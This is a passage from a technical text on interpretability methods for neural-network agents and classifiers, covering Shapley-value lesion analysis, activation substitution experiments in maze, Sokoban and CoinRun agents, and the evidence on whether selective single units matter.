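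The standard method is to silence all the units, restore them one at a time in a random order, and record the change in performance after each. The average change when a unit is restored, taken over many random orders, is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. With 64 units, using 1,000 orders means testing about 64,000 networks. At 100 episodes each, this could take 1.3 billion steps, more than 200 times as many as training.

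For the same total number of episodes, testing more orders with fewer episodes each usually gives a more precise estimate. Suppose a unit's true gain has a standard deviation of 0.3 across orders, and shortcut use is near 50 per cent, where random variation is greatest. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.031 with 100 orders and 100 episodes per network, and about 0.012 with 1,000 orders and 10 episodes per network.

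In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) reduced the computation for image classifiers in two other ways. They stopped testing an order once so many channels were silent that the network's performance had collapsed, and counted the remaining channels' gains as zero. They also concentrated sampling on channels that might still rank in the top 100 by value, instead of estimating every value equally well. In a classifier with 2,976 channels, the second change cut the number of samples from around 100,000 per channel to under 10,000 for most channels.

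In a larger classifier with 17,216 channels, silencing the ten with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and silencing the top 20 reduced it to 8 per cent. Silencing 20 random channels made no difference. The method therefore found channels that accuracy depended on, although matched channels would have been a stronger comparison than random ones.

Estimating contributions still takes a lot of computing time for large models. Dixit and colleagues took just under nine days on one GPU to estimate values for 256 components of the language model Mixtral 8x7B, using 1,000 orders. The components were "experts", blocks of the network that the model switches on selectively, so the analysis was still much coarser than one of single units.

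Calculating values for only the eight cue-sensitive units also keeps the network closer to normal, because the other 56 units stay intact. If all 64 were restored in random order, an average of half the other units would still be silent when a given unit was restored. Many of the gains would be measured in badly damaged agents that might never reach the shortcut. However, if some of the other 56 units duplicate the work of the eight, all eight may have values near zero.

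The investigator also has to choose what a silenced unit outputs. Ghorbani and Zou used each channel's mean output, while Dixit and colleagues set hidden units in their digit classifiers to zero. The problems that zeroing causes in single-unit ablation, described earlier, are likely to be worse here because the method silences many units at once.

### From single lesions to joint lesions

Researchers began using Shapley values in lesion studies because single lesions gave unreliable results. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) concluded that even simple neural systems need experiments with multiple lesions. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) then introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*. They tested it on a model of a neural system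 and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of a neural system. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) applied the method to networks that control artificial agents. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) applied it to genetics as well as neuroscience, and noted that changing a single element of a biological system often has little visible effect.

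Artificial networks suit the method because the investigator can silence any combination of units. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, applied it to 148 stroke patients. With eight brain regions per hemisphere, they needed scores for 256 combinations of damage, but had fewer than 80 patients for each hemisphere. They trained a statistical model to predict the missing scores, so their estimates of each region's contribution also depend on that model's accuracy.

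### A small network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single lesions with joint lesions in an agent small enough to examine in detail. The agent played Space Invaders, in which the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots descending aliens and avoids their fire.

The agent's network had 19 units ("nodes" in the paper) and 51 connections ("links"). An evolutionary algorithm produced it by repeatedly mutating and recombining networks and keeping the best, which changed both the wiring and the weights. A separate network compressed each game frame into six numbers. The agent received the numbers for two frames at a time, so that it could tell which way the shots were moving, and chose among six actions.

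Fakhar and Hilgetag ran the algorithm 32 times and selected a network that had scored 1,300 points. It then averaged 337, below the human average of 1,652 but above the 148 points from random play. It averaged 175 when it received random numbers instead of the game, and 129 when they shuffled its weights, so it was using its input to some extent.

They first silenced every node and cut every link, one at a time, and had the agent play 8,192 games with each lesion. To silence a node, they cut all the links into and out of it. They then used 1,000 random orders to estimate Shapley values, separately for nodes and links. This required playing 16 games with each of about 70,000 combinations of lesions. In the table, negative numbers denote inputs, and 0 → 0 is a link from node 0 to itself.

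| | Single lesions | Joint lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Most important node | −1 and −9 | 0 |
| Node 0 | Silencing it had little effect | Highest value |
| Nodes that lowered the score | 4 and −5 | −4 |
| Most important link | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Link −4 → 0 | Cutting it had little effect | Large negative value |

The results of the single lesions seem contradictory. Cutting the link from node 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other single link, but silencing the whole node, which cut that link and ten others, did almost no damage.

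Node 0 is the output for doing nothing. Input −4 excites it, and its link to itself inhibits it. When the experimenters cut only the inhibitory link, node 0 became so active that the agent kept choosing to do nothing and scored far fewer points. When they also cut the link from −4, node 0 was no longer overactive and the agent's performance recovered. Silencing node 0 did little harm because it removed both links at once.

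In a simplified version, the agent scores 0 if it freezes and 1 otherwise, and it freezes only when the exciting link is present without the inhibitory one. Restoring the inhibitory link adds 1 to the score if the exciting link is already back and nothing if it is still cut, so its Shapley value, the average over the two orders of restoration, is 0.5. Restoring the exciting link subtracts 1 if the inhibitory link is still cut and changes nothing otherwise, so its value is −0.5. Cutting one link at a time would give 1 for the inhibitory link and 0 for the exciting one, which would not show that the two links oppose each other.

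Neuroscientists call this kind of recovery a paradoxical lesion effect. The best-known example is the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion partly restores vision that an animal lost through the first. Fakhar and Hilgetag looked for similar pairs by calculating interactions among all the links. The two links to node 0 had the strongest positive interaction, and a few other pairs also showed the effect. The number of pairs is uncertain because they used 100 orders instead of 1,000 and counted only interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

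They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between nodes' activities. Lesions that changed these correlations more tended to lower the score more, but the changes were unrelated to the Shapley values. Two measurements from the same single lesions can therefore agree with each other and still miss effects that joint lesions reveal.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave biased results and that joint lesions were more accurate. Their strongest evidence is the link −4 → 0, whose potential for harm appeared only when they cut other links as well. The evidence from node 0 is weaker. If silencing the node in an otherwise intact network does little, its high Shapley value must come from combinations in which other nodes are silent too. The mechanism they describe doesn't explain why restoring the node would help in those combinations, because silencing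 or restoring it removes or restores both links together. A single lesion is still the right test of whether the intact agent needs node 0, and it shows that the agent mostly does not.

They studied one network, and its wiring was wasteful because it had evolved a link to suppress an unhelpful input instead of losing the input. It is unknown how often such pairs occur in larger networks. But units in a GRU layer also connect to themselves and to one another, so a maze investigator has reason to test pairs of units even when one of the two has no effect alone.

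### Mechanism, timing and tuning

A Shapley value measures how much a unit contributes, but not how it does so. Fakhar and Hilgetag used the values to decide where to look, then traced the wiring and recorded activity to learn that one link inhibited node 0 and another excited it. Dixit and colleagues likewise say that their values identify what each part of a model does but don't explain how.

A value for a whole episode also doesn't show when the unit mattered. One unit might detect the shortcut when it first comes into view, and another might hold that information until the agent turns. If the agent needs both, they could have equal values. To separate them, the investigator can silence units during one stage of the episode at a time and recalculate the values for each stage.

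Dixit and colleagues developed a version of the method that gives a unit a separate value for each element of the output, such as each pixel of a generated image. An investigator could use it with recorded observations from the maze to find a unit's contribution to each action logit at each step. However, a contribution at step 30 might come from information that the unit passed to other units at step 10. Starting the silencing at different steps would help to determine whether it does.

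A unit can also have a high Shapley value without responding to the cue. At a locked door in the corridor of doors, units A and C are both active, and the agent turns back with probability 0.88 if both are intact, 0.12 if only one is, and less than 0.01 if neither is. Each unit therefore has a Shapley value of about 0.44, although only A responds to the lamp and C is active at every door.

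## Changing a unit's value to see whether behaviour follows

Substitution means giving a unit the value it would have in another situation, then checking whether the agent acts as it would in that situation. In the corridor of doors, units A and C have equal Shapley values, but A passes this test and C does not, because only A's value depends on the lamp.

Substituting a unit's value is a more specific test than removing the unit because it lets the experimenter predict a particular action. Many kinds of damage make an agent perform worse, but few make it act correctly for a different situation. A substitution deliberately gives the network false information, which an ablation should avoid.

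The predicted action must also be one that damage is unlikely to cause. Giving a unit its pink-wall value when the passage is open should send the maze agent the long way round, but damage that made it miss the gap could do the same. The reverse substitution is a better test. If the passage is closed and the unit is given its value from an open episode, the agent should head for the pink section and push against it, which damage alone is unlikely to cause. A cue that can appear in many places allows an even stricter test, because damage will rarely send the agent to the one place that the new value indicates.

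### The test in the shortcut maze

The investigator runs two copies of the trained network. One copy, the recipient, controls the agent in an open maze. The other, the donor, has its own memory but doesn't control the agent. At each step, the donor receives the observation the agent would have had from the same position and heading if the wall section had been pink and closed. The investigator copies one unit's activation from the donor to the recipient. Since both copies follow the same path, only the wall section can make their activations differ when the copying starts.

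Copying begins when the section first comes into view, because the two networks are identical until then. It stops when the agent commits to a route. If it continued after the agent entered the gap, the donor would need an observation from inside a wall. The copied value should go into both the actor's input and the GRU's memory. If it reaches only the actor, the recipient's memory will still contain the true value.

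The investigator chooses the predicted action before making the substitution. In a fixed-state test, this is the donor's most probable action, and only states where the two networks' most probable actions differ are useful. Suppose the recipient would go forward and the donor would turn left. If the recipient turns right after the substitution, the prediction has failed even though the recipient's behaviour has changed.

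In rollouts, the investigator can measure how far behaviour moves towards the donor's with

$$T = \frac{y_{\text{substituted}} - y_{\text{recipient}}}{y_{\text{donor}} - y_{\text{recipient}}},$$

where $y$ is the share of episodes in which the agent heads for the wall section. $T$ is 0 if the substitution has no effect and 1 if the agent behaves just as it would in the donor's situation. The table gives invented results.

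| Substitution | Heads for the section when it is open | Heads for the section when it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0% |
| Cue-sensitive unit, value from the opposite wall state | 30% | 62% |
| Cue-sensitive unit, value from another episode with the same wall state | 94% | 1% |
| Other units, changed by a similar amount | 93% | 2% |

For open episodes, $T = (30-96)/(0-96) \approx 0.69$. For closed episodes, $T = 62/96 \approx 0.65$. The unit therefore strongly influences behaviour in both directions, but the rest of the network still has some information about the true state of the wall.

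The third row controls for everything else the unit conveys. Its values must come from different starting positions, because a donor with the same start and the same wall would supply exactly the value the unit already had. That version is worth running once, since any change in behaviour would reveal a bug. For a fair comparison, the investigator should also repeat the opposite-state substitution with values from different starting positions.

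The fourth row checks whether changing any unit by a similar amount would have the same effect. The investigator can take values for other units from other episodes, chosen so that the change in activation multiplied by the length of the unit's outgoing weight vector matches that of the cue-sensitive unit. Copying these values from the paired donor would be too weak a control, because a unit that does not respond to the wall has almost the same value in both networks.

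Several results would count against the claim that the unit tells the policy about the wall:

- Behaviour stays the same in both directions, although this could also mean that other units override the change.
- The agent avoids the open shortcut but does not approach the closed one, which general damage could explain.
- The agent wanders and stops reaching the goal.
- Values from episodes with the same wall state change its route just as much.

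A positive result would still not show whether the unit signals colour or geometry. A donor that sees a white, closed section can help distinguish the two. If the unit's value from that donor also sends the recipient the long way round, the effect does not depend on the colour pink.

Joshi and colleagues warn that claims about what a language model would have done in one particular case are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Such claims are easier to check in the maze because the investigator can put the wall back, restart the agent from the same position and see what it does.

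### Channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applied substitution to a larger agent that earlier researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region in the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. They concentrated on mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. Because it often fails to go to real cheese, even a perfect substitution would not always redirect it.

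The network had 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, it had 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations corresponding to locations in the image. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids by eye with the cheese in different places and found that 11 channels tracked the cheese's location.

They then replaced the activations of all 11 channels with values from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the channels influence the agent through the cheese's location. They also seem to influence it in other ways, since the action sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place. However, the 40 per cent includes every change of action, even if the new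 action did not lead towards the substituted location.

As a further control, Mini and colleagues replaced 11 randomly chosen channels. This time they averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

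Changing the cheese's location increased the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels. The figures are small, perhaps because the cheese doesn't affect the best move at most squares. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels conveyed only the cheese's location, and that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects on the agent's actions.

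### Editing the location by hand

Mini and colleagues also tried to send the agent to places of their choice. In one cheese-tracking channel, they set the activation at the grid position corresponding to the target to +5.5, changing only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The agent often went to that part of the maze, but they could not send it everywhere. Steering it was harder when the target was far from the path to the top-right corner.

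To compare methods, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to take each step of the direct path to the target. For a path of $t$ steps, the score is the geometric mean of the action probabilities:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Across all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, editing the one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and setting an activation in all 11 channels to +1.0 gave 0.695. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. The paper shows that comparison as a heatmap and gives no average for real cheese, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

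These scores do not measure how often the agent reaches the target. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole path without a pause or detour 1.3 per cent of the time. At 0.695 it would do so twice as often, 2.6 per cent of the time. It could also reach the target by a less direct route, which the scores do not take into account.

Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location, because real cheese steered the agent more effectively than editing the 11 channels did. That is plausible, but setting one activation by hand in each channel may also be a poor imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces. Copying the channels' natural values from a maze with cheese at the target would help separate these explanations. If real cheese still worked better, that would be stronger evidence that other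 channels track it.

In another experiment they changed the whole layer at once. They recorded its activations at the agent's starting square with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the layer's activations at every square. At the starting square, this recreates the activations of the cheese-free maze exactly, so the agent has to act as if there were no cheese. Only the other squares can therefore test whether the subtraction works, and there the agent often behaved as if the cheese were hidden, though in a few mazes it did not. A difference recorded in one maze also worked in others if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, which suggests that the difference depended more on the cheese than on the walls.

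### Planned moves in Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues changed the moves a Sokoban agent was about to make, whereas the cheese experiments changed where an agent was heading. Their earlier ablation had shown that the Sokoban agent needed the values stored in 59 of its recurrent channels. To find out what each channel represented, they inspected all 96 by hand during play. Many were active at squares from which a box or the agent would later move in a particular direction. Some channels predicted moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others 10 to 50 steps ahead.

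They then edited the channels according to these labels to change the action the agent was about to take. They tested the edits on 10,000 moves.

| Channels | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Future moves of boxes | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future moves of the agent | 10 | 53.2% |
| The agent's next action, marked at its own square | 4 | 98.9% |
| The agent's next action, spread over the whole grid | 4 | 99.7% |
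| Several directions combined | 29 | not listed |
| Locations of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | not listed |
| No label | 21 | not listed |

Editing the box and agent channels together succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time. The figure for the agent channels alone was lower because they affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude moves where it was.

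The edits with the highest success rates are the weakest evidence of planning. They change the channels that spread the next action over the grid, which feed the final layers that choose it, so these edits are close to choosing the action directly. The box channels are further from the output, so their 86.3 per cent success rate is better evidence that the agent acts on a stored plan. Taufeeque and colleagues compared these success rates with those of edits based on linear probes (82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the agent), but not with those of equally large edits to unrelated channels. They also set the values by hand instead of copying them from another episode, so some edits may have created unusual combinations of activations.

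A small case study tests the plan more directly. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished paths for the same box into the network's memory, one 13 moves long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer path. When they left the longer path three squares short and the shorter path two, it chose the shorter one. This fits their account that the network extends each path a little at a time and tends to choose the first to connect, whatever its total length. Changing only the next move could not have shown this.

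They also tested how the network abandons a bad plan. It puts negative activations at obstacles, and these spread back along the planned path and erase it. They found cases in which a planned square next to a negative one had lost more than half its activation, then made the negative value positive. The plan survived in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels, but in 48.9 per cent in the short-term channels. They point out that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as suppressing competing moves.

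Taufeeque and colleagues leave the 21 unlabelled channels unexplained and describe them as not very useful, but ablating the group of 37 channels that includes them reduced the solve rate somewhat. The researchers also cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan.

### Making an agent blind to an object

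*Understanding RL Vision* (2020), an earlier study of the video game CoinRun, removed information instead of substituting it, but also compared the edited agent with one in a different situation. Hilton and colleagues identified features in a convolutional layer that detected buzzsaws and left-moving enemies, both of which the agent has to avoid. They edited the weights of the next layer so that that layer no longer received one of these features. Each feature lay almost entirely in one channel, so the edit was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

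If the edit makes the agent blind to buzzsaws, the agent should hit them as often as an unedited agent does when the buzzsaws are invisible. The researchers tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Left-moving enemy | Right-moving enemy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
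| Edited to miss left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were highly selective. The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies in the third row is probably not an exception, since enemies can change direction. But the edits only partly blinded the agent. By the same calculation as for $T$, the buzzsaw edit had $(12.76-0.37)/(32.20-0.37)$, or about 39 per cent, of the effect of making buzzsaws invisible. Without that comparison, the rise from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent could have been mistaken for near-total blindness. Repeating the edit raised the figure from 39 to only around 50 per cent before the agent's other abilities suffered. The researchers concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

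### When other units carry the true cue

Partial control is to be expected if several units pass on the same information. Suppose four units in the maze agent each lower the forward logit relative to the left logit by 1.5 when the pink wall is present, and that in an open episode the forward logit is 3 higher than the left logit. The table shows what happens as the investigator gives more of these units their pink-wall values, assuming forward and left are the only two actions.

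| Units substituted | Difference between logits | Goes forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 4 | −3 | 5% |

If the agent always takes its most probable action, substituting the value of any one of these four units would not change what it does, although all four matter equally. Investigators should therefore look at action probabilities as well as choices, and substitute the values of groups of units as well as single ones.

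Substitution can also reveal duplicates that removal misses. In the corridor agent with two copies of A, silencing one copy has no effect. But giving one copy its lamp-on value at an unlocked door makes the agent turn back 88 per cent of the time, because either copy alone is enough to make it turn back. An effect in only one direction can therefore indicate redundancy, if the controls rule out general damage.

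### Values outside the usual range

A substitution can also succeed for the wrong reason, if an extreme value activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes this problem and a way to avoid it. The agent played Heist, a maze game in which it collects blue, green and red keys to reach a gem. In a test maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms, it went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

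The experimenters could redirect the agent by setting one location in a channel to a high value, much as Mini and colleagues had done, but most of the successful values were well above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. Adding 4.8 to every activation in a layer made the agent go to the green key first 94 per cent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52 per cent of the time. A possible explanation for the first result, given in the thesis, is that activations normally rise as the agent collects keys, so a higher value may imitate a later stage of the game. The second result remains puzzling, and according to the summary, neither change necessarily works through the network's usual method of choosing a target.

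Better evidence came from setting activations to zero, which is within their normal range. Strongly negative activations seemed to mark parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the experimenters set the activations for three arms to zero, the agent went to the fourth in every test. It still avoided the zeroed regions when they moved the objects between arms. The channels therefore seem to mark places worth visiting, whatever object is there. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce this effect.

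Holding hidden units at a fixed value has also changed how robot policies behave. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. They chose hidden units whose outgoing weights favoured words related to "fast" or "slow", then held groups of 10 or 20 at a fixed value during simulated tasks. The robot's hand moved 27.73 per cent farther on average when they held the "fast" units than when they held the "slow" ones.

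This comparison shows that the two interventions had different effects, but not that the "fast" units made the robot faster than normal. The effect also varied widely, with standardised differences from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one comparison apparently showed a small difference in the opposite direction to the one expected. In their tests on a physical robot arm, Häon and colleagues added three useful comparisons: no intervention, a change to the written instruction, and the same intervention on random units.

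A fixed value may be one that the unit never has. Copying recorded activations avoids this problem for each unit, although the combination with the other units can still be unnatural. The maze investigator can check for this by moving the unit from its own value to the donor's in small steps:

$$a(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{recipient}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{donor}}$$

If the agent uses the unit to respond to the wall, its action probabilities should shift towards the donor's before $\lambda$ exceeds 1. If they don't shift until $\lambda$ reaches 5, the shift probably depends on a response that the unit never triggers in the maze.

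## Why single units can mislead

Every method described so far starts with individual units that respond to the pink wall. This is a good starting point if well-tuned units are usually the important ones and if a few of them contain the network's information about the wall. Experiments on image classifiers, untrained networks and navigating agents cast doubt on both assumptions, although several of these experiments have weaknesses.

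### Selective units in image classifiers

In an image classifier, the closest thing to a cue is the class of object in the picture. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored how strongly each hidden unit favoured one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

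Here $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation for all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit's mean activation is the same for every class, and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. They then silenced units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on new images rose.

| Network | Images | Rank correlation between selectivity and damage |
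|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, fully connected | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.095 |
| 11 layers, convolutional | Small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | −0.428 |
| 50 layers, convolutional | Photographs (ImageNet) | Selective channels mattered no more than others |

In the CIFAR-10 networks, the more selective channels tended to matter less. In the digit network, silencing many of the highly selective units had very little effect.

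A unit with a high selectivity index can carry less information about the class than a unit with a lower one. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active for exactly one of them has an index of 1 and carries 0.47 bits about the class, while a unit that is equally active for five of them has an index of 0.38 and carries 1 bit. However, Morcos and colleagues repeated their analyses with mutual information and found much the same pattern, so the choice of score probably doesn't explain their results.

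The way damage was measured may explain more of the result. Morcos and colleagues silenced units by setting them to zero, then averaged the damage over all images. A unit that is active for one class in ten is already at zero for the other 90 per cent of images, so silencing it can't affect them. Silencing a unit that is active for every class can affect every image, so averaging makes the most selective units look less important.

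### Overall accuracy and accuracy on one class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou and colleagues (2018) measured how silencing a single unit affected accuracy on each class. They confirmed that it did little harm to accuracy averaged over all classes. But a unit's selectivity, like several of its other properties, predicted reasonably well how much silencing it would harm accuracy on particular classes.

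These findings are compatible, because silencing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier has 100 equally common classes, and silencing one unit cuts its accuracy on zebras from 80 to 30 per cent. Overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. It might not fall at all, because the network may also stop mistaking other animals for zebras. A gain of 5 points on each of ten other classes would cancel the loss. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that Zhou and colleagues found gains of this kind, and that the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit was selective for.

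How well selectivity predicts damage to a class is less clear. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any class, and describes it as relatively weak. The minus sign presumably means that the paper counts a drop as a negative change. Selectivity therefore accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that drop. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant.

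The same thing can happen in the shortcut maze. If an agent trains with $p = 0.1$, the passage is open in one episode out of ten. If removing a unit lowers shortcut use by 50 percentage points in open episodes, it would change the route in only 5 per cent of all training episodes. An investigator who averaged over all episodes could easily miss the unit.

### Training a network to be less selective

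Silencing a unit in a trained network shows what happens when the network loses something it learned to rely on. As Leavitt and Morcos point out, it can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Redundancy also makes the results harder to interpret. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which silencing units one at a time gave results that agreed with Morcos and colleagues, but silencing increasing numbers of units together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

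Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added the average selectivity index of the network's units, $\overline{SI}$, to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative $\alpha$ penalises it. They trained 20 networks from different seeds at each setting.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
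|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Rose by over 2% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| All networks tested | Increased | Fell significantly |

The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single units into weighted sums of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos estimated the highest selectivity that any such sum could have. That estimate also fell, so the penalty seems to have suppressed selectivity more generally.

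These results are strong evidence that image classifiers can do without highly selective units, but weaker evidence about how an ordinary classifier works, because a network trained under a penalty may solve the task differently. They also concern selectivity for a class, which is the answer a classifier is trained to give, whereas a cue such as a pink wall is more like a feature of the image. Morcos and colleagues did not test selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment by Ukita in which silencing units tuned to edge orientation did more harm than silencing less tuned ones.

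One could run a similar experiment on the maze agent by penalising each unit's squared difference in mean activation between open and closed episodes. If the agent still learned the shortcut, this would show that the task doesn't require strongly tuned units, but the network could still carry information about the wall. For example, if each of the 64 units kept a d-prime of 0.3, with independent noise, a guess based on one unit would be right 56 per cent of the time. The sum of all 64 would have a d-prime of $0.3 \times \sqrt{64} = 2.4$, and a guess based on it would be right 88 per cent of the time.

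### Place-like units in networks that don't navigate

If tuned units also appear in networks that have never navigated, their presence in a navigating agent is weak evidence of what they are for. Luo, Mok and Love tested whether they do appear in such networks in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. They moved a simulated agent around a square area in a virtual laboratory and recorded 24 views at each of 289 locations. They then passed these images through networks trained to recognise objects and through copies of them with random weights.

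Many units met the criteria neuroscientists use for place cells, head-direction cells and border cells, which fire near the edges of an enclosure. Most of them responded to more than one spatial variable. Linear decoders trained on a layer's activations could also estimate the agent's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall much better than chance, even in an untrained network.

Luo, Mok and Love then removed the most strongly tuned units and trained new decoders on the rest. The decoding error hardly changed, even when they removed a large share of the tuned units, and removing the same number of randomly chosen units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder increased the error more, but the remaining units still carried some spatial information. They conclude that the tuned units have no special role in representing space.

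With a retrained decoder, this test shows whether the information exists elsewhere in the layer, not whether anything depends on the removed units. In the corridor of doors, units A and B both signal the red lamp. If an investigator removes A and trains a new decoder, the decoder can read the lamp perfectly from B. But B's outgoing weight is zero, so the agent can't use it and walks into locked doors.

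One of the paper's reviewers raised a related objection, that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is neither surprising nor a measure of spatial cognition. The reviewer said that supporting the claim would require lesioning tuned units in a network that actually navigates. Banino and colleagues ran this kind of experiment and found that silencing the most grid-like units did more harm than silencing random ones. Luo, Mok and Love's networks did not perform a navigation task, and the reviewers noted that their paper does not cover grid cells.

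The reviewers also doubted that the units were as place-like as real place cells. Most of the tuned units depended on heading, which suggests that they responded to particular views. One reviewer pointed out that spatial cells in rodents keep firing in the dark. Luo, Mok and Love replied that they meant their networks as a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. They saw the networks as a simple alternative that researchers should rule out before giving a special role to a newly discovered type of cell. The results support this more modest claim better than the title's claim of "superfluousness".

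### Faint activity and large contributions

It is also risky to dismiss a unit because its activation barely changes. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) shows why. The study used an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the weights from the hidden units to the output and leaves the hidden units' other weights at their random starting values. The network had 36 hidden units and learned to continue a chaotic sequence of numbers, with its own output feeding back into the hidden layer.

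Researchers used Shapley values to divide the network's output at every time step into contributions from each unit. Unit 32 made a large contribution even though its activations stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007. Across the network, the correlation between a unit's activity and its contribution ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

One reason single units can mislead is that a unit's contribution depends on its outgoing weights as well as its activity. In a network analysed by Fakhar and colleagues, the unit with the largest output weight had a small range of activity but a widely varying contribution, while the unit with the smallest weight showed the opposite pattern. They found the same tendency when they repeated the analysis with 50 random seeds. The scale of a unit's activity can also be arbitrary. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative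 input and leave a positive input unchanged. Dividing such a unit's incoming weights and constant term by 100, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100, makes its activity 100 times smaller without changing the network's output.

Later nonlinear steps also change what an activation contributes. Fakhar and colleagues showed this by adding 30 sine waves and passing the sum through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Two inputs are enough to see the effect. Suppose the output is $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ and $x_2$ is always 0.5.

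| $x_1$ | Output | Change from adding $x_2$ first | Change from adding $x_2$ second | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The same activation of $x_2$ contributes about half as much in the second row because $x_1$ has already brought the output close to its maximum. Recording $x_2$ alone would not reveal this difference.

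The result for unit 32 doesn't show that the intact network depends on it. The unit's contribution is an average over combinations in which many other units are silent, and because the output feeds back, silencing any unit can alter the activity of the others. Silencing unit 32 alone would test this dependence more directly. In the maze agent, a unit that barely varies can still affect the next layer if its outgoing weights are large, so those weights should be checked before the unit is left out. A unit with a standard deviation of 0.005 and outgoing weights of total length 60 affects the next layer as much as one with a standard deviation of 0.3 and weights of length 1.

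### A cue carried by two units

Information about the wall might not be readable from any one unit. Suppose two units in the maze agent respond both to the pink wall and to the agent's position. Write $c$ for the state of the wall (1 if present, 0 if absent), and let $n$ be −0.5, 0 or 0.5 when the agent is on the left, in the middle or on the right of the arena. The two activations are

$$a_1 = 0.5c + n, \qquad a_2 = 0.5c - n.$$

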